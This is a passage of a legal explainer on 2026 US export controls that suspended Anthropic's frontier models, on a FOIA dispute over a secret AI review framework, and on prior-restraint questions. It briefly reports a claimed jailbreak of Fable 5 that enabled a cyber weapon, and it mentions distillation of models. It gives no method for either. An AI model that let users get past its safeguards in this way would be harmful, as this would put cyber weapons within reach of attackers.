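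One of his two legal grounds was section 744.22 of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. Under this rule, the agency may tell a company that "specific exports" need a licence because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea. The rule defines a military-intelligence "end use" narrowly, as work on weapons and other military items that supports a military-intelligence service. But it also covers any export for a military-intelligence "end user", and it names Russia's GRU as one.

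If access to Fable 5 was an export, this rule would easily have let Commerce stop Anthropic from serving the GRU. Applying the rule to the whole world is harder to justify. The government's best argument rests on the word "diversion", since someone in Moscow could use an account opened in Paris, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality. That could justify controls well beyond the named countries. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic's own foreign engineers were an unacceptable risk, or how every export to every foreigner can be a "specific" one. Mayer Brown thought the risk finding had some basis in public facts but found no precedent for the worldwide requirement.

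The licence that Lutnick told Anthropic to seek would also have been hard to get, because BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial. The rule makes no exception for users such as a British hospital.

The other ground was ECRA's provision on emerging technology, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1). It allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required", so Congress clearly had letters like Lutnick's in mind. But the power covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Under that subsection, the president leads an interagency process to identify technologies essential to national security, and the process must include a public comment period.

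In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Representative Liccardo's office, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed this process. Kessler later testified that "is informed" letters do not need the interagency review that licence applications get. That is a reasonable answer for section 744.22, which doesn't require such a review, but not for section 4817, under which the agencies have to identify a technology before Commerce can control it. The government could cite BIS's 2018 request for public comment on a list of possible emerging technologies that included AI, but inviting comments on an entire field falls well short of identifying frontier models as a technology to control. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

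Congress also set general aims for export controls, and both sides could cite them. One aim is to keep items away from people who want to disrupt critical infrastructure, which is close to what officials feared from Fable 5. Others are to focus controls on core technologies and to keep the system transparent and predictable. A confidential letter covering every foreigner in the world fits those aims poorly, but they are probably too general to make the letter unlawful.

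### Weights, answers and use

The letter named two models but did not say what Commerce was controlling. Rozenshtein distinguished three possibilities: the models' weights, the dangerous content they might produce, and any access to the running models.

Weights are the easiest to fit into export law. An employee who carries a copy of them to Toronto has taken a working model out of the country. According to the Harvard Law Review, giving a foreign employee access to the weights in the United States is probably a release of technology too. That is open to doubt, because a file of numbers that only a computer can use resembles object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes. BIS would presumably reject the comparison, since it classified weights as technology when it wrote a control on them in January 2025.

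Customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would not have cut off their online access. It would have restricted Anthropic's foreign researchers, and Rozenshtein pointed out that the company might have needed some of them to fix the safeguards.

Customers do receive the model's answers, and if an answer explained how to build a controlled item, the developer would have given the customer technology, just as if an engineer had emailed the same instructions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016) lists a "written exchange" of technology as one kind of release. But few answers contain such instructions. A control on answers would cover certain conversations, not a whole model, and it would have to identify the item the information helps someone build. Lutnick's letter did not mention answers or identify any such item.

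That leaves use of the model, which is what the directive stopped. Under the same regulation, a foreigner's inspection of an item is a release only if it "reveals" technology or source code. Someone who asks Fable 5 to draft a contract learns what the model can do but nothing about how to build it. The regulation also covers releases that someone causes with "access information", meaning passwords and keys that unlock protected technology. A customer's login doesn't unlock the weights, so that provision doesn't help Commerce either.

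Explanations from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also suggest that using a model over the internet is not in itself an export. Its *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) rewrote the agency's definitions, partly to deal with cloud computing. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS explained then that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release. BIS had also issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 under which remote use of software is not an export unless the user receives technology or source code. Mayer Brown found all three opinions still on the agency's website at the end of June, after the directive had taken the opposite position.

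BIS can reverse an advisory opinion. An agency that reverses itself normally has to give a court a good reason, but ECRA's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act largely frees BIS from having to do so.

Harvard Law Review suggested that Anthropic could also have relied on the exception for published software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified software from the EAR once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". A subscription open to anyone who wants to buy the published information is one way to make it available.

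The exception fits Fable 5 poorly because Anthropic had let the public use the model but had not given out copies that people could pass on. It fits Mythos 5 even worse, since only selected partners could use that model. But the exception also poses a problem for Commerce. If using a model counts as receiving it, then Anthropic had already given Fable 5 to any member of the public with a subscription, which closely resembles publishing it.

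The law is much clearer for open models. Unclassified weights are generally outside the EAR once a developer posts them for anyone to download and share, so Commerce could not issue a directive like the June one for an open model already on the internet.

### A prompt from Toronto and a prompt from San Jose

Suppose that two Canadian software developers, one in Toronto and one in San Jose, send the same prompt to a model on a server in Oregon. The developer in San Jose has a temporary work visa. (With a green card, she would not be a foreign person, and the EAR would treat her like an American.)

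Whether anything has been exported depends on the response each user receives. The prompts themselves are not exports, because the one from Toronto enters the United States and the one from San Jose never leaves it.

| What the model sends back | Developer in Toronto | Developer in San Jose |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary answer, such as a correction to a web page | At most an export that needs no licence | At most a deemed export that needs no licence |
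| Controlled technology or source code | An export to Canada | A deemed export to Canada |
| A controlled program as object code | An export to Canada | No deemed export |
| The model's weights | Nothing, because they stay in Oregon | Nothing, because they stay in Oregon |

BIS exempts Canada from many of its requirements, so even controlled technology can often go there without a licence. Under the ordinary rules, the model's developer could usually answer both prompts without seeking permission.

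Under the June directive, Anthropic could not answer either of them without a licence, whatever the prompt was about. Legion's engineers were in the same position as the developer in Toronto. An American on holiday there would also have lost access, because the directive covered every destination and every foreign person. A Canadian with a green card in San Jose could legally have kept access, but Anthropic could not tell who she was.

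Commerce kept to this theory when it eased the controls on 26 June, since its exemption for Mythos 5 partners, as reported by Semafor, expressly included "their foreign national employees". American staff at US companies had never needed permission. The exemption mattered to those companies because Anthropic could restore the model without checking every employee's nationality.

### The government's best arguments

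Congress wrote that an export "includes" sending an item abroad or releasing technology to a foreigner, which suggests that the list may not be complete. That would help the government in a case like Legion's, where the challenger would have to show that Commerce had broken a clear prohibition. However, BIS used stricter wording in its own regulation, where "Export means" the listed transactions. An agency generally has to follow its regulations until it changes them.

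Commerce could also argue that customers can extract part of a model by using it. In distillation, a rival sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which gives the rival's model some of the original's abilities without access to the weights. Anthropic would find it difficult to dismiss this risk, because it has often warned that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek use distillation.

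Harvard Law Review answered with a comparison to object code. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet BIS does not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison works well for the developer in San Jose but less well for the one in Toronto, because the exclusion covers only transfers inside the country, and sending object code abroad is an export. Even so, distillation takes a huge number of prompts, so the risk of it would better justify restricting bulk use by suspicious customers than cutting off a developer asking about a bug.

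The government can tie a model's dangerous answers more closely to existing law. Since 2022 the Commerce Control List has included some hacking tools and the technology for developing "intrusion software". If a foreigner got past Fable 5's safeguards and obtained detailed help with such software, Anthropic might have released controlled technology. The control exempts information shared to report and fix software flaws, so it often wouldn't cover a list of bugs.

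To get from there to a ban on all use, Commerce would have to argue that it couldn't wait. Rozenshtein thought a blanket ban would need a preventive justification, namely that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop the model from giving the dangerous answers. Loveless (2026), an export lawyer, defended that approach in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, describing a fast suspension as the conservative choice because officials can stop the deemed export first and settle the technical merits later.

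That is sensible when a company is about to send out something it can't take back, such as a dangerous answer. But Loveless assumed there was a deemed export to stop. Since 2016, BIS has held that potential access is not a release, and an answer nobody has asked for yet gives only potential access.

### What each side claimed about the jailbreak

The state of Fable 5's safeguards affects the case for a preventive ban and whether the risk was "unacceptable" under section 744.22, but it doesn't affect whether using a model is an export.

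David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials reluctantly turned to export controls after Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

Anthropic called the jailbreak minor and, according to Rozenshtein's summary, claimed that the government had known about the vulnerabilities before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved Fable 5's release. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

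Kessler gave a third account to the House in July, when a member asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report, but said of the letter, "It wasn't based on a phone call." He said the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI did this kind of assessment within Commerce.

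Neither CAISI nor BIS has published that evaluation. The only reported opinion from CAISI's researchers is praise for Fable 5's safeguards, relayed by Anthropic. That praise could be consistent with Kessler's testimony if CAISI thought the filters were good but the model was so capable that even a small gap in them was dangerous.

Before anyone reported the jailbreak, officials were already worried about who could use Mythos. They considered export controls after Anthropic gave access to a South Korean telecommunications company, according to *Lawmakers demand answers on administration's Anthropic restrictions*, an article reposted by Representative Liccardo's office. Anthropic withdrew the company's access, and the administration held off. This earlier concern makes Lutnick's stated fear of diversion more believable. The episode also suggests that officials could have addressed specific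 concerns by asking Anthropic to drop individual customers.

No official has published evidence that a foreign military intelligence service had used Fable 5 or was about to. Section 744.22 requires only an unacceptable risk, so the government would not have needed to prove actual use. But a judge able to review the finding would have wanted more than the letter contained.

### A narrower control on helping foreign spies

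Commerce has another power that would have avoided the argument over whether using a model over the internet is an export. ECRA lets the government control activities by US persons, including American companies, that relate to foreign military intelligence services. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote rules under that power in 2021, in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities*. The rules apply even when the items involved are not subject to the EAR.

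Under these rules, Commerce could object to Anthropic giving the GRU useful help without deciding whether an answer from Claude is technology or whether the GRU has received a model. These rules fit the fear Lutnick described much better than the deemed-export rule does. But they would not have justified cutting off a software developer in Toronto with no connection to military intelligence, and they would have left Fable 5 available to nearly everyone.

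### The abandoned control on weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a public rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which added the weights of the most powerful models to the control list and set new limits on exports of AI chips. The threshold for models was 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training, and open models were exempt.

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, nearly four months after Trump's inauguration and two days before companies had to start complying. Some accounts wrongly suggest that Trump cancelled it as soon as he returned to office. The rule's formal status is less clear. Harvard Law Review wrote that BIS rescinded it that month, but in June 2026 Mayer Brown called the change a "non-enforcement policy", which would mean that the text could still be part of the regulations.

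Either way, the rule could not have supported the June directive, because it controlled model weights, which Anthropic's customers never had. BIS could enforce the rule against a company for sending a copy of its model to a foreign data centre, but not for answering prompts from users abroad.

Mayer Brown suggested a more direct option, which is for BIS to use 0Y521, a temporary category on its control list for items it wants to control before it has written a permanent entry. If BIS published the technical features that concerned it there, every developer could see whether its model was covered, and BIS would not be singling out one company. Unless BIS also changed its definition of an export, it would be unclear whether the control covered people who only use the model. Kessler told the House that he expected more rules on frontier models but did not think more regulation "equates to more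 national security".

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which Legion also cited, suits online services better than export law does. The act covers transactions with foreigners, which can include services even if no item changes hands. The Treasury Department already uses this power to stop Americans from providing some cloud-based services to Russia.

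Trump would still have needed a suitable emergency. The Harvard Law Review considered the one he declared in 2019 over foreign adversaries exploiting weaknesses in American communications technology, but thought it a poor fit. That emergency was aimed at technology coming into the United States. It also depends on identifying particular adversaries, so it would be hard to apply to a country such as Canada.

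IEEPA's exemption for informational materials, known as the Berman Amendment, would have been another obstacle. Congress passed it to keep sanctions from blocking books, films and news. Legion argued in its complaint that Fable 5 and its answers qualified. Treasury has traditionally applied the exemption only to material that already exists when the parties make their deal, which would exclude answers that a model writes on request. The statute's wording is broader, so a court might disagree with Treasury.

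This exemption also limits section 4817, ECRA's provision on emerging technology. Under section 4817(b)(4), the secretary may not use the provision to control any technology that IEEPA's exemptions describe. Harvard Law Review treated the exemption as a limit that export law lacks, which is true of the EAR in general but not of section 4817. If a court decided that a model's answers were informational materials, Lutnick could not have relied on section 4817 to stop Anthropic from sending them abroad and would have had only the military-intelligence rule left.

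The government could point out that the Berman Amendment does not protect some exports that were already controlled for security reasons under an older export law. No court has applied the exemption or its exceptions to an AI model's answers. Whether the Constitution protects those answers is a separate question.

### The Remote Access Security Act

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend ECRA so that BIS could regulate foreigners' remote access to items under its control, including access over the internet.

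Mayer Brown took the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS needed more authority to regulate remote access. Five months later, Lutnick acted as if BIS already had that authority, which makes the bill awkward for the administration. Courts give limited weight to bills that haven't become law, and some supporters may only have wanted to remove doubt about BIS's existing authority. The bill is more persuasive alongside the three advisory opinions, because BIS had also told companies for years that remote use was outside its rules.

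The bill was still pending on 30 June 2026, and there is no public sign that the Senate had passed it by early December. Like the bills on model review, it will expire on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

If the bill did pass, it would settle most of the question about the developer in Toronto. Commerce would still have to show that the model was an item subject to its export controls and find a licence requirement that covered an ordinary Canadian. The bill would not make section 744.22 fit that developer any better than it did in June.

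### The position since June

Lutnick ended the controls but did not abandon the legal theory behind them. In his letter of 26 June he reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust the scope of license requirements", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Spencer Fane's client note *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* points out that the letter ending the controls four days later set no criteria for bringing them back and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

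In August 2026, a group of senators asked the administration what standards it uses to restrict exports of frontier models and access by foreign nationals. Their letter, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (*Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026), gave officials 30 days to send an unclassified reply. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of a reply.

No court has decided whether using a model over the internet is an export. BIS has not announced a change to its definition of a release or withdrawn its opinions on cloud software. A lawyer relying on them today would probably advise a developer that it can serve a customer in Toronto without a licence. Anthropic's lawyers could have given the same advice on 11 June.

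## Whether agencies may withhold the framework

The framework for voluntary review is still secret, unlike the export control regulations. In a letter to Protect Democracy on Friday 30 October 2026, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) refused, on behalf of all four agencies in the records lawsuit, to release any of the framework. ONCD had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and was withholding every page. Protect Democracy has posted the letter and the accompanying Vaughn index, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes both in detail.

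The refusal came despite an agreement the two sides reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The agreement probably covered which records the agencies would look for and when they would respond, since Protect Democracy's lead counsel said in mid-September that she expected to settle a "production schedule". An agency can keep to a schedule and still claim exemptions, so ONCD did not necessarily violate the agreement.

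### What the agencies found

This was the government's second response. The first came in mid-September, when OSTP, the White House science office, sent 132 pages, nearly all of them redacted. The AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that he learned almost nothing from them except that OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, were included in the conversation.

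On 15 September the two sides narrowed the request to four categories: the framework's text, the documents identifying trusted partners, the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE, and the terms given to companies that join GOLD EAGLE. The second category was a gain for Protect Democracy, because none of the six categories in its original request had mentioned trusted partners. In return, Protect Democracy dropped its request for the names of GOLD EAGLE's members and of the developers taking part in the framework.

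| Records withheld | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI laboratories identifying trusted partners (emails and one Commerce Department letter) | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

According to the index, the withheld framework is only seven pages long. The messages about trusted partners went from the government to the laboratories and identified organisations cleared for early access to a model. ONCD said the names came from confidential customer lists submitted to it. That fits Altman's reported memo about customer-by-customer approval better than it fits the idea that OpenAI was merely keeping officials informed, although the index does not show whether officials ever rejected a name. The last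 message is dated 17 September, so officials were still naming partners nearly seven weeks after they finished the framework.

The index contains no terms for GOLD EAGLE. Companies may have joined without written terms, though that would be surprising for a programme that depends on their lawyers' confidence. The agencies may also have searched in the wrong place. FOIA requires a search reasonably calculated to find the records, so Protect Democracy can ask the agencies to explain under oath where they looked, especially at Treasury, which leads the clearinghouse.

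The record that ONCD offered on legal authority is also odd, because it is a draft of the executive order, written nine days before Trump signed the final version and two months before the agencies finished the framework. If nobody wrote a later analysis, the administration may have thought that a voluntary arrangement didn't need one, though the watchdogs would draw a less generous conclusion.

### Who has to prove what

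A judge in a FOIA case decides anew whether each exemption applies, and the agency must prove that it does. Judges traditionally read the exemptions narrowly, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado did in a case about Justice Department records. The Supreme Court has been less supportive of that tradition since 2019, when it said that courts may not arbitrarily narrow an exemption any more than they may expand one.

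An agency needs only one valid exemption for each passage it withholds, so Protect Democracy has to defeat all three exemption claims to have the framework released.

### Exemption 1: classified records

Exemption 1 covers records that officials have properly classified under an executive order on national security secrets. The main order is Executive Order 13526, from 2009. It requires that an official with classification authority classify the information and that the government own, produce or control it. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, such as intelligence methods or the vulnerabilities of systems related to national security, and the official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could cause.

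ONCD wrote that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". The 2009 order classifies information as Confidential if its release could cause "damage", Secret if it could cause "serious damage" and Top Secret if it could cause "exceptionally grave damage". ONCD's phrase matches none of these exactly. It may be loose drafting, but a judge will want to know which level the government means.

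The White House official's remark of 3 August is a bigger difficulty. It implied that the framework was unclassified, and Protect Democracy quoted it in its complaint. On 4 August, White House staff showed the framework to employees of several AI companies. Under the 2009 order, anyone who sees classified information needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. Some of those employees may have had clearances, but it is unlikely that all of them did.

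The government could explain this by saying either that the framework was classified all along and the official was speaking loosely, or that someone classified it later.

Late classification is legal. Officials may classify a record even after someone has requested it under FOIA, but the 2009 order then adds conditions:

- the government must not already have disclosed the information to the public under proper authority;
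- officials must consider each document separately, not a whole group at once;
- the head of the agency, the deputy head or the senior official responsible for classification must take part personally or direct the work.

Protect Democracy sent its request on 7 August, so those conditions apply if anyone classified the framework after that date. The D.C. Circuit accepted a classification made after a request in *Goldberg v. Department of State* (1987), and judges don't always order release when an agency has made a procedural error. But the government will have to tell the court who classified the framework and when. The 2009 order also forbids officials to classify information to hide a violation of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. A classification that followed a lawsuit, after an official had implied that the framework wasn't classified, would raise the question of whether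 it had one of those purposes, but wouldn't prove that it did.

Showing the document to companies probably did not forfeit the exemption. In *Students Against Genocide v. Department of State* (2001), the D.C. Circuit let the government withhold reconnaissance photographs that the American ambassador had shown to members of the UN Security Council, because nobody had released them to the general public. The leaks to Axios did not forfeit the exemption either, since only an official and documented disclosure can override a valid classification. The August meeting is therefore useful to Protect Democracy mainly as evidence that nobody then considered the text a national security secret.

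The D.C. Circuit usually accepts an agency's prediction that disclosure would harm national security if the prediction seems logical or plausible. The government could plausibly argue that a spy would want to know how agencies store a developer's unreleased model or what capability triggers a review. It would be much harder to argue this about the name of the office that a developer should contact.

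The government also has to explain in detail why it is withholding material. In September 2025, in *Project for Privacy and Surveillance Accountability v. ODNI*, a judge of the court now hearing Protect Democracy's case considered two passages that the intelligence director's office had withheld under Exemptions 1 and 3. According to the Department of Justice's summary, the judge found "little more than boilerplate language" in the office's explanation and said that deference to an agency "is not equivalent to acquiescence". If ONCD's eventual sworn statement is no more detailed than its letter, the court could raise the same objection.

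The classification claim looks weaker for most of the 28 messages. Officials are not allowed to send classified information over ordinary email, so either they used a secure system that the laboratories could also use, or the messages were unclassified when sent. Control is also a problem, because a laboratory that gives ONCD a list of its customers still has the list and can normally tell anyone who they are. The government could classify its own reasons for clearing an organisation, but it would have more trouble classifying the fact that a bank uses an OpenAI product.

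### Exemption 3: the cybersecurity sharing law

Under Exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act, an agency may withhold information that another statute requires or allows it to keep secret. Courts decide case by case which statutes qualify, and the Justice Department keeps a list that marks the statutes on which courts have disagreed. Statutes enacted since 2009 qualify only if they expressly cite the exemption.

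ONCD relies on CISA 2015, the law that protects companies when they share threat information. That law cites the exemption and requires agencies to withhold, "without discretion", any cyber threat indicator or defensive measure that a company shares with the federal government under the Act. If the framework or the messages contain such material, it stays secret without the judge weighing competing interests.

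But the framework is hard to fit into those terms. Rules for reviewing models don't describe a threat, so they aren't cyber threat indicators. A defensive measure is something applied to a computer system, or to the information on it, to detect, prevent or reduce a threat. The government might argue that the framework's rules for guarding an unreleased model are a defensive measure, since the definition includes a "procedure". Even then, the Act protects what companies share with the government, and the government wrote this document and showed it to companies. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, so a sentence that reproduced a laboratory's own security technique might qualify, but it seems unlikely that such sentences fill all seven pages.

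The partner names, at least, went from the laboratories to ONCD, which is the direction the law covers. But the name of a hospital or a power company does not describe a threat and is not itself a defensive measure. The government's best argument is that early access to a powerful model is a defensive measure, because trusted partners use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers find them. That would make the list of partners information about a defensive measure. But Congress did not extend the protection for defensive measures to information about who uses them.

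This argument also creates a problem for the administration, because CISA 2015 bars agencies from using information that companies share under it to regulate those companies' lawful activities. If the Act protects the laboratories' customer lists, then officials used information they were forbidden to use for regulation to decide who could have a commercial product. The government would reply that approving names in a voluntary scheme is not regulation, which again raises the question of whether the laboratories consented.

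The government might have had a stronger case under another statute, a 1959 law that protects nearly all information about the NSA's functions and activities. Courts read that law broadly, and because the NSA helps run the tests, it could cover passages describing the agency's part in the review. According to Bot Mutiny, ONCD did not cite the law in October, but the government could still try to cite it before the judge rules.

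### Exemption 4: the laboratories' customer lists

Exemption 4 protects trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from someone else. ONCD claimed it only for the 28 messages.

The leading case is *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper wanted to know how much each shop in the country took in from food stamps. For decades, courts had generally asked whether releasing such information would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test 6–3. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is required.

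ONCD has a good case on this test. Companies often keep their customer lists private, and a list of customers trusted with an unreleased model is more sensitive than most. Executive Order 14409 called for confidentiality protections in the framework, which could count as an assurance of privacy. However, the earliest messages predate the framework by five weeks.

Protect Democracy can reply that the exemption covers only information the government obtained from outside. If officials added or removed a name or attached a condition, that decision is the government's own information.

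Protect Democracy can also point to *CREW v. Department of Justice* (2023), in which a watchdog group sought records about the companies that helped the Bureau of Prisons obtain an execution drug. The D.C. Circuit held that information is not "commercial" merely because its release could hurt a company's business, and it sent the case back for a better explanation. A customer list is more obviously commercial than the identity of a government contractor, so the precedent helps Protect Democracy only a little. It would help more if the messages resembled a government access roster.

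Third, the exemption doesn't cover any name that the laboratory or the customer has already made public. Before releasing confidential business information, agencies normally have to ask the company that supplied it whether it objects. OpenAI said in June that it didn't want government-shared partner lists to become the norm. If it told ONCD that it didn't object to publication, the government could hardly keep claiming to protect OpenAI's confidential information.

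### Exemption 5 and the rule against secret law

Exemption 5 covers memos and letters sent within or between agencies if the government could refuse to hand them over in an ordinary lawsuit. ONCD cited the exemption's privileges for presidential communications, deliberation and legal advice. It did not claim the exemption for the messages to laboratories, which makes sense because their recipients were outside the government.

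The deliberative process privilege protects the discussion before a decision so that officials can give frank advice and change their minds, but it does not protect the decision itself. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the retailer wanted memos in which the labour board's general counsel explained whether to bring complaints against employers and unions. The Supreme Court ordered the release of the memos that closed a case, because they were final and showed the rules the office applied. It let the board withhold the memos that began a case, because they were lawyers' preparation for litigation. Courts call the rules an agency actually applies its "working law", and an agency can't use Exemption 5 to keep them secret.

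A framework that tells developers how to submit a model and officials how to handle it looks like working law. A White House official called the framework complete. Fortune reported that the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, and officials were clearing partners well into September.

The government could answer that the text was still a draft. According to Forlini, people at the August meeting suggested a further event about it. But an agency can't avoid the working-law rule by following a document and never finalizing it. If officials have used the July text to handle even one model, the government will find it difficult to call the text mere discussion.

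The government could instead argue that a voluntary framework is not law at all, because it binds nobody. The D.C. Circuit rejected a similar argument in *Tax Analysts v. IRS* (1997). The IRS head office had been sending its field staff legal advice that they did not formally have to follow. The court held that the advice stated the agency's considered view of the law and that the agency had to release most of it.

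The presidential communications privilege is potentially a bigger obstacle, because it can cover final documents as well as drafts. It protects communications with the president and his closest advisers about presidential decisions. The nearest precedent is *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), in which the government refused to release an unclassified directive on foreign aid and development signed by President Obama. Judge Ellen Segal Huvelle read the directive herself and ordered its disclosure, because it did not reveal how the president had reached his decision and officials had circulated it around the executive branch, far beyond his inner circle, as an instruction to follow. She criticised the government for claiming, in effect, a right to govern by "secret law".

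The privilege seems even less likely to cover the framework. Trump told agencies to write it, apparently for use with private companies, and White House staff then showed it to those companies. The D.C. Circuit held in *In re Sealed Case* (1997) that the White House had given up the privilege for specific documents it voluntarily revealed to outsiders.

Judge Huvelle's decision does not bind other judges, and one of her colleagues ruled more favorably for the government in the same year. In *EPIC v. NSA*, a privacy group had asked for a secret presidential directive on cybersecurity. Judge Beryl Howell held that FOIA did not apply because the White House had kept control of the directive, so it was not an agency record. The government released most of the text in 2014, while the group was appealing. It would be harder to argue that a document is not an agency record when the president ordered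 agencies to produce it and ONCD has listed it as responsive to a FOIA request.

The draft executive order, by contrast, comes before a decision by definition. According to Bot Mutiny, the index describes it as including a discussion of legal authorities between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department unit that advises the executive branch. In *Electronic Frontier Foundation v. Department of Justice* (2014), the D.C. Circuit let the government withhold an opinion from that office about how the FBI could obtain telephone records, because the office had only given advice and could not set FBI policy, and the FBI had not adopted its reasoning.

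To overcome that precedent, Protect Democracy would need evidence that officials expressly adopted the legal discussion as the basis for the framework. ONCD helped the group's case slightly by identifying the draft as the record of the programme's legal authority. But a record can discuss authority without being the agency's official position on it, and Trump cited only the Constitution and the laws in the final order.

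The administration is making similar claims elsewhere. Associated Press' *Trump administration invokes executive privilege* (2026) reports that the Justice Department refused, in a letter of 6 November, to release a memo on whether Trump could accept a jet from Qatar. A White House official told the news agency that FOIA does not cover memos in which cabinet secretaries advise the president. Legal advice to a president about his own decision is close to the core of what the privilege protects, so the government could win that case and still lose one over the framework, which is a set of instructions for software companies.

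### Harm and separable passages

Since 2016, agencies have been allowed to withhold an exempt record only if they reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. The harm requirement adds nothing to Exemption 3 and little to Exemption 1, which already depends on a prediction of damage. It matters most for Exemptions 4 and 5.

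ONCD (2026) said in its latest annual FOIA report that it confirms in its response letters that it has considered foreseeable harm. That statement alone won't satisfy a judge. In *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. FBI* (2021), the D.C. Circuit required a focused and concrete explanation of how releasing the particular material would impede the agency's future deliberations. ONCD could probably explain why lawyers would write less frankly about a draft order if they expected to read their comments in the press. It is difficult to see how releasing a finished rulebook that officials had already presented to the industry would make anyone less frank.

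The federal appeals court in New York held in 2022 that the harm under Exemption 4 must be to the commercial or financial interests of the company that supplied the information. That harm fades with time. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 generally on 9 July, and the list of organisations that had it two weeks early was more than four months old when ONCD withheld it. Competitors might still learn something from the list about OpenAI's largest customers, but could no longer use it to guess who had an unreleased model.

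Agencies must also release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. Protect Democracy asked for this in August, citing *Mead Data Central v. Department of the Air Force* (1977), in which the D.C. Circuit said an agency should describe how much of a document is exempt and how that material is spread through it. ONCD replied that none of the 60 pages contained anything it could release.

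That is the least convincing claim in the letter. The 28 messages must have dates, senders and recipients, and the index already discloses the date range. An official could black out the partners' names and release the rest. OSTP did roughly this in September, when it released heavily redacted pages that still showed who was in the discussion.

Agencies should also be able to separate the parts of the framework they may withhold from the rest. Trump's order lists subjects the framework must cover, including confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. The framework's headings can hardly be more sensitive than the order. According to Axios' sources, the text also includes a statement that nothing in it restricts open models after release. The government would struggle to show that disclosing this statement could damage national security, and companies that publish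 open models have an interest in reading it.

### What is likely to come out

The draft executive order is the record most likely to stay secret in full. Both the deliberative and the legal-advice privileges fit it well. Judges also often let agencies withhold whole drafts, because a reader could compare a draft with the final version and see what changed.

The 28 messages will probably be released with the names removed. Some names might be released later if Protect Democracy can show that a partner has already announced its access or that a laboratory doesn't object. The one letter from Commerce may be Lutnick's letter of 26 June, as the index description and dates are consistent with it. If so, journalists have already reported much of its contents, and only the annex of approved organisations is still unknown.

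The framework has the best chance of substantial release, because the claims under Exemptions 3 and 5 look weak for most of it. The outcome then depends on Exemption 1, where judges are most reluctant to overrule officials. A judge who doubted the classification could ask to read the document privately, as Judge Huvelle did, and this would be quick because it is only seven pages long. The most likely result is a redacted text that shows the procedures but not any thresholds, test details or storage arrangements. The whole document could remain secret if the government provides a detailed sworn statement from the official who classified it.

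Normally the agencies would now file sworn statements defending each exemption and ask for judgment, and Protect Democracy would respond with its own motion. As of early December 2026, there is no known ruling on the exemptions, and no known briefing on them since the October letter.

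## Whether holding back a model restricts protected speech

If the framework becomes public, developers will know what officials ask of them, but not whether officials could require it. A law or order that required review would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech. Legion could have made a First Amendment argument in its June lawsuit but did not, as the news site SAN (2026) noted. As of early December 2026, no court is known to have decided whether holding back an AI model restricts speech.

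### The argument against needing permission

A prior restraint is a government order or licensing rule that stops expression before publication. American courts are more hostile to prior restraints than to almost any other limit on speech, because the public never gets to judge what the censor suppressed. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government said publication would damage national security.

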